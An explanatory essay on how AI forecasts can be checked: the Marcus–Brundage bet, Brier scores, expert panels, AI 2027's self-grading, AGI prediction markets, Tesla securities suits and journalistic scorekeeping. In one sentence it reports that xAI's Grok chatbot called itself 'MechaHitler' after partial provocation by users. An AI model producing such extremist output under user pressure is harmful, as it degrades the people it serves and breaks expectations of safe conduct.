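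If AI text can fool experienced judges, the panel will have to be careful about how it tests the writing, even though a prize-winning short story is far from a Pulitzer-calibre book. A reader had suggested giving the judges unfamiliar books and asking which were by AI. The AI would pass if they grouped one of its texts with the award-winning human ones. The judges couldn't unfairly mark a book down for being artificial, but a convincing imitation of prize-winning prose could pass without being especially good.

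### Zero tasks, or nearly eight?

Marcus wrote in September 2026 that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Brundage's most recent forecast appears to be from 2025, when he expected, "very roughly", something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. This is a weaker claim than the odds he accepted imply, because someone could believe it without being 90.9 percent sure that AI would solve eight particular tasks. He had also thought that AI capable of causing an incident with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would arrive in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rated this "likely false".

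Marcus's count is defensible if AI has to meet every word of the terms and someone has to have run the test. But it seems to understate what AI can do. On a generous reading, AI can probably answer questions about a new novel and write 10,000 lines of working code, and it may be close to passing the tasks on games and formal proofs. Those four and the discovery task would make five, if the Riemann proof holds up and the judges accept it. Adding films, obituaries and legal briefs would make eight, the number Brundage needs.

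If AI fails at the books and screenplays, Brundage must win all eight of the other tasks. Even if he had an independent 90 percent chance on each, he would win all eight only 43 percent of the time. He could then lose the bet if the judges were strict on a single task, for example by deciding that "bug-free" means no bugs at all, that "almost any" game includes the most complicated ones, or that one invented case in a hundred briefs is too many. The decision on discoveries is the most important, because if it went against him he would need a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

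Disputes of this kind arise even when forecasters judge their own predictions, as *hurtling through 2026* shows. Its author had made forecasts about games, mathematics and other areas, and thought in August that AI had clearly met one of the mathematical ones, but found on checking that the result was more ambiguous. The author delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, and Marcus and Brundage's judges could presumably do the same.

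The deadline could affect the outcome as much as the wording. At a conference in October 2026, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). That would be between October 2027 and April 2028, so Brundage could lose by a few months even if Turner's forecast is right.

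### What a win for either side would show

Marcus and Brundage agree that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Failure wouldn't be strong evidence that it hadn't, and they don't claim it would be. One reader thought AI would be much smarter than the average person by 2027 and still considered the bet a good deal for Marcus, because hardly anybody can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery.

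Suppose an onlooker thinks AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. She also thinks AI would have a 40 percent chance of passing eight tasks if AGI arrives and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. A win for Brundage should raise her estimate that AGI has arrived to about 90 percent, while a win for Marcus should lower it only to about 21 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how success could be stronger evidence than failure, the reverse of the problem with Barnett's benchmarks.

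The list also leaves out things that many people would expect of a general intelligence. One reader wanted AI to do all the work of an IT department for a month without help, including answering users' questions, fixing faults and planning for updates that go wrong. Another wanted AI to get a whole new class of questions right after a person told it why an answer was wrong. Apart from the video game task, little on Marcus and Brundage's list tests this kind of learning, and none of the ten tasks requires AI to hold down a job.

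## Do other ways of checking forecasts work better than bets?

Musk could ignore Marcus's offer because a bet needs two willing people. Some other checks also need the forecaster's cooperation, but traders, journalists and shareholders can test a public forecast without it.

| Method | Must the speaker take part? | How precise the claim becomes | What an error costs the speaker | Who is likely to hear the result |
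|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bet | Yes | As precise as the written terms | The stake and some reputation | Followers of the two bettors |
| Scored forecasts | Yes | A probability for each fixed question | A worse score | People interested in forecasting |
| Self-grading | Yes | As precise as the original prediction | Some reputation | Readers of the original prediction |
| Prediction market | No | As precise as the market's rules | Nothing, unless the speaker trades | Traders, and the public if the press reports the price |
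| Press or outside grading | No | Often no more precise than the speaker's words | Some reputation | Possibly the public that heard the claim |
| Securities suit | No | Limited to what the speaker said and knew at the time | Possibly large damages | Investors and news readers |

### Scoring many forecasts

A common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the forecaster Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None did, so he scored (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. He would have scored 0.16 if a model had succeeded. If he had said 50 percent, he would have scored 0.25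 either way.

Exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. If he believes the probability is q but states p, he expects to score

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when he states what he believes. If he thinks an event is 20 percent likely but says 60 percent, he adds 0.16 to his expected score. This rule therefore gives him a reason to state his actual probability, whereas accepting a bet shows only whether that probability is above or below the break-even point.

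Scores become informative when there are many of them. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to each of 100 separate events. If she is right, there is about a 99 percent chance that at least 70 of them will happen. If the true chance of each is 60 percent, there is only about a 2.5 percent chance that at least 70 will happen. A single event is much less informative because it is likely to happen in both cases.

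One unusually fast year of AI progress can make many AI forecasts wrong together, so they aren't fully independent. A forecaster can also get an excellent average by answering easy questions, so scores are best for comparing people who answered the same questions. In one such comparison, where lower scores are better, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with strong records across many subjects, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model in its sample. A forecaster would match the superforecasters by giving a 72 percent chance to the actual outcome of every question, and would match GPT-4.5 by giving it 68 percent.

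The institute also surveys AI scientists, executives, economists and superforecasters every month. In late 2025 it asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

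One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three in total, and none had solved more than one. The median expert's forecast of 14 percent equals about two problems, so it was off by about three. This is still a clear miss, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of AI than the percentages suggest.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a survey was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Some respondents apparently judged by how hard the test sounded and ignored the existing trend, much as Barnett did with MATH.

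*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI executives' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Given the coding result, this disagreement doesn't prove the executives wrong. The median expert also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem such as the Riemann hypothesis by 2040. If the Riemann proof that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 is correct, the event came about 13 years before the deadline, but a 60 percent forecast would score 0.16, the same as if the proof had come in 2039. To measure errors in timing, the panel needs to give probabilities for several dates.

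None of this applies to an executive who doesn't want to take part. The institute's post quotes panellists without naming them, so even one who is badly wrong may face little public embarrassment.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

AI 2027, the scenario that Alexander helped write, makes enough numerical predictions to check in detail. Two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, did so in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026).

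For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. A result of 1 means progress was on pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when they published the scenario in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The rise took about six months instead of the predicted two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

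AI also improved more slowly on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than they had predicted. They expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Overall, they estimated that progress on their numerical predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario.

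In the scenario, AI progressed from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If they had bet on the original dates and lost, onlookers would have learned that the scenario was too fast but not by how much.

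Their method left them many choices, though. They averaged the results within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging all 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed both sets of figures and put the less flattering set in the headline.

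They also had to decide which forecast to grade. METR's time horizon for an 80 percent success rate had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 had seen that faster curve, and an opponent in a bet would surely have insisted on using it.

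The graders scored "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, using their own revised estimates of both the starting point and the later level. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that the low result came mostly from a change of mind about the level of uplift, and was unsure how best to handle this. In the comments on its post, the AI Futures Project said it wished it had better estimates.

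Lifland and Kokotajlo had even more freedom in grading the verbal predictions. They judged most of these to be on pace, including one that companies would update their models "frequently". A reader objected that they had never said what "frequently" meant, and would have given them a B or B-minus. They also predicted that incidents as extreme as some from 2023 and 2024 would no longer occur. In 2025 xAI's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly provoked it, so they left it unclear whether this counted.

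Another annual publication, the State of AI Report, grades its own predictions. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Because the predictions have no probabilities attached, a reader can't tell whether 48 percent fully right is an excellent record on long shots or a poor one on near-certainties.

### What an AGI market predicts

The exchange Kalshi lets people bet real money on whether any company will achieve AGI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows prices that imply a 64 percent chance before 2029, 71 percent before 2030 and 73 percent before 2031. But the market pays out if a company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, and the rules don't require anyone to test the system. The announcement must be explicit, so "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" isn't enough.

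The prices make more sense as a forecast of announcements than of AGI itself. If no company has announced AGI before 2029, they imply a 19 percent chance of an announcement that year (7/36). If none has before 2030, the chance for that year is only 7 percent (2/29). It would be strange for AGI to become less likely as AI improved. Traders may think that a company that hasn't used the word by then is deliberately avoiding it, although a lack of trading could also explain the small difference between the prices for the two later dates.

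A company's reasons for using the word "AGI" can change even if its technology doesn't. OpenAI had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until it was judged to have reached AGI, so announcing AGI could have saved it a lot of money. In April 2026 the two companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of progress, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a product briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", then said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

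Brockman's statement might be an official announcement or just his own opinion. Kalshi's rule seems strict enough to exclude it. A similar market, described in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, accepts an announcement by OpenAI or "an official representative of the company", which arguably describes Brockman. Musk's statement in November that superintelligence had arrived wouldn't count in either market, because he named no company and didn't mention AGI.

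Traders therefore have to predict how an exchange will interpret its rules. a16z crypto's *What to do when prediction markets fail*, written by an investor in the industry, gives several examples. More than $200 million was bet on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. News outlets described his clothes at a NATO summit as a suit, but the market reversed its initial decision and settled on "No". In another market, traders correctly predicted the day a US government shutdown would end, but lost because a government website was updated a day late.

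AGI markets can also be very small. In June 2026 the market on an OpenAI announcement had 504 traders and $78,000 in total trades, less than a tenth of what Marcus himself offered to bet. About $9,000 was available to trade against, so one person could probably have moved the price. By contrast, The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on a single OpenAI model release.

Long deadlines make prices harder to interpret. Suppose an exchange pays no interest, traders could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, and they expect to wait four years for their money. A "Yes" contract that costs 73 cents and pays $1 is attractive only to someone who thinks the event more than 89 percent likely. The "No" contract, at 27 cents, is attractive only to someone who thinks it less than 67 percent likely. Anyone whose estimate falls between those figures has no reason to trade, so the price could be far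 from the true probability without traders correcting it. "Yes" contracts that pay out as soon as a company makes an announcement, rather than at the deadline, narrow this range.

Real money doesn't necessarily make a market more accurate. In 2004 Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared real-money and play-money exchanges' predictions of American football results and found no significant difference in accuracy. That finding may not extend to AGI, because football games have clear results within hours. Comparing current AGI markets doesn't settle the question either. The Information compared real-money odds of 11 to 15 percent that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year with even odds on Manifold, a play-money market, that AGI would arrive before 2036, but those odds are for different events and deadlines.

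A prediction market can operate without Musk's permission, as one did on whether he would accept Marcus's bet. But he loses no money if he is wrong, and the public may never see the market's price. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* in January 2026 that prediction markets had grown from millions to billions of dollars in monthly volume, yet most news sources still didn't cite them. Sports made up 81 percent of Kalshi's trading.

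### Can shareholders sue over a bad forecast?

American securities law can hold an executive liable for a forecast, but only under narrow conditions. Shareholders who allege fraud have to show that the statement was false or misleading when the executive made it, and that the executive meant to deceive or was deliberately reckless. A 1995 statute also protects statements about the future that come with meaningful warnings.

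Tesla has repeatedly benefited from these rules. In 2018, a judge dismissed a shareholder suit over its missed target of making 5,000 cars a week. The judge wrote that securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets", as quoted in Shearman & Sterling's *Northern District of California Dismisses Securities Class*. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in January 2021, even though factory staff had suggested to Musk that the target was unreasonable, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021).

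A later suit concerned statements Musk made about self-driving cars between 2019 and 2023, including several about when Tesla would achieve full autonomy. A federal judge ruled for Tesla on 30 September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that she found most of the statements too general to support a claim, not false when made, or protected as statements about the future.

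The shareholders lost their appeal on 2 December 2025. Three Ninth Circuit judges held in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions. The shareholders had not adequately alleged that Musk didn't honestly believe full autonomy was possible on his schedule. Tesla had told California regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", and it had repeatedly warned investors that the technology might take longer than planned. The judges also thought Musk's share sales were weak evidence of fraud, partly because he needed money to buy Twitter.

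The court decided that the shareholders hadn't alleged enough for the case to continue. It didn't find that Musk's forecasts were sincere or reasonable. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but the judges refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). By April 2026 Tesla was trying to get another investor suit over self-driving dismissed, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations", according to Ruscoe's *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (2026).

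A forecaster who loses a bet loses money even if he was sincere. Sincerity can be a defence in a shareholder suit, so the law penalises some lies but not honest bad forecasts. Musk's 2024 sentence about AI, which Marcus quoted in full, began with "My guess is", so a court would very probably treat it as an opinion too.

Customers have got further in court than shareholders. In August 2025 a judge allowed some Tesla buyers to sue as a group over self-driving claims. According to Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, nobody disputed that Tesla had yet to provide a car that could drive itself across the country. Buyers could point to a feature they had paid for and hadn't received, which is much easier to check than whether AGI has arrived. The decision didn't establish that Tesla was liable, and Tesla appealed. The case also shows that it can be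 hard to prove who saw a claim. Musk had over 200 million followers on Twitter, but two of the posts at issue had drawn only about 300 and 2,000 engagements.

### Journalists and outside graders

The easiest check is to compare a new forecast with an old one. In December 2025, Musk reportedly said that xAI might achieve AGI as soon as 2026. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) noted that when a Google product manager asked him in May 2024 how long it would take to reach AGI, he answered, "Next year." That answer was easier to hold against him because it had none of the hedges from his interview a month earlier.

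Marcus wants journalists to make this kind of comparison, and it can appear in the same article as the new claim. Musk doesn't have to agree to it, and readers who never look at a forecasting site will see it. A journalist who remembers only the failures can still mislead readers, so a fair record should include every dated prediction, including those that came true.

Some outsiders try to compile fuller records. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge, and states what evidence would change each verdict. Sceptics' predictions have also been checked. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu reviews those of a widely cited critic of AI, first disclosing his own past positions so that readers can look for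 bias.

Outside graders can't recover details that the speaker never gave. *2025 in AI predictions* rated Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as "Mostly false", but added that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate. Giving the claim a Brier score would be even harder, because Musk said "probably" without giving a number. A miss would score 0.81 if he meant 90 percent, but only 0.26 if he meant 51 percent, which is slightly worse than a 50 percent forecast would score.

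An interviewer could have asked for the missing details before publishing the claim. When Musk made his guess to Nicolai Tangen in April 2024, Tangen could have asked him for a percentage and for one thing AI would be able to do by the end of 2025 that it couldn't yet do. Musk might have refused, but listeners would have heard the refusal, while most of them probably never knew that he ignored Marcus's offer.
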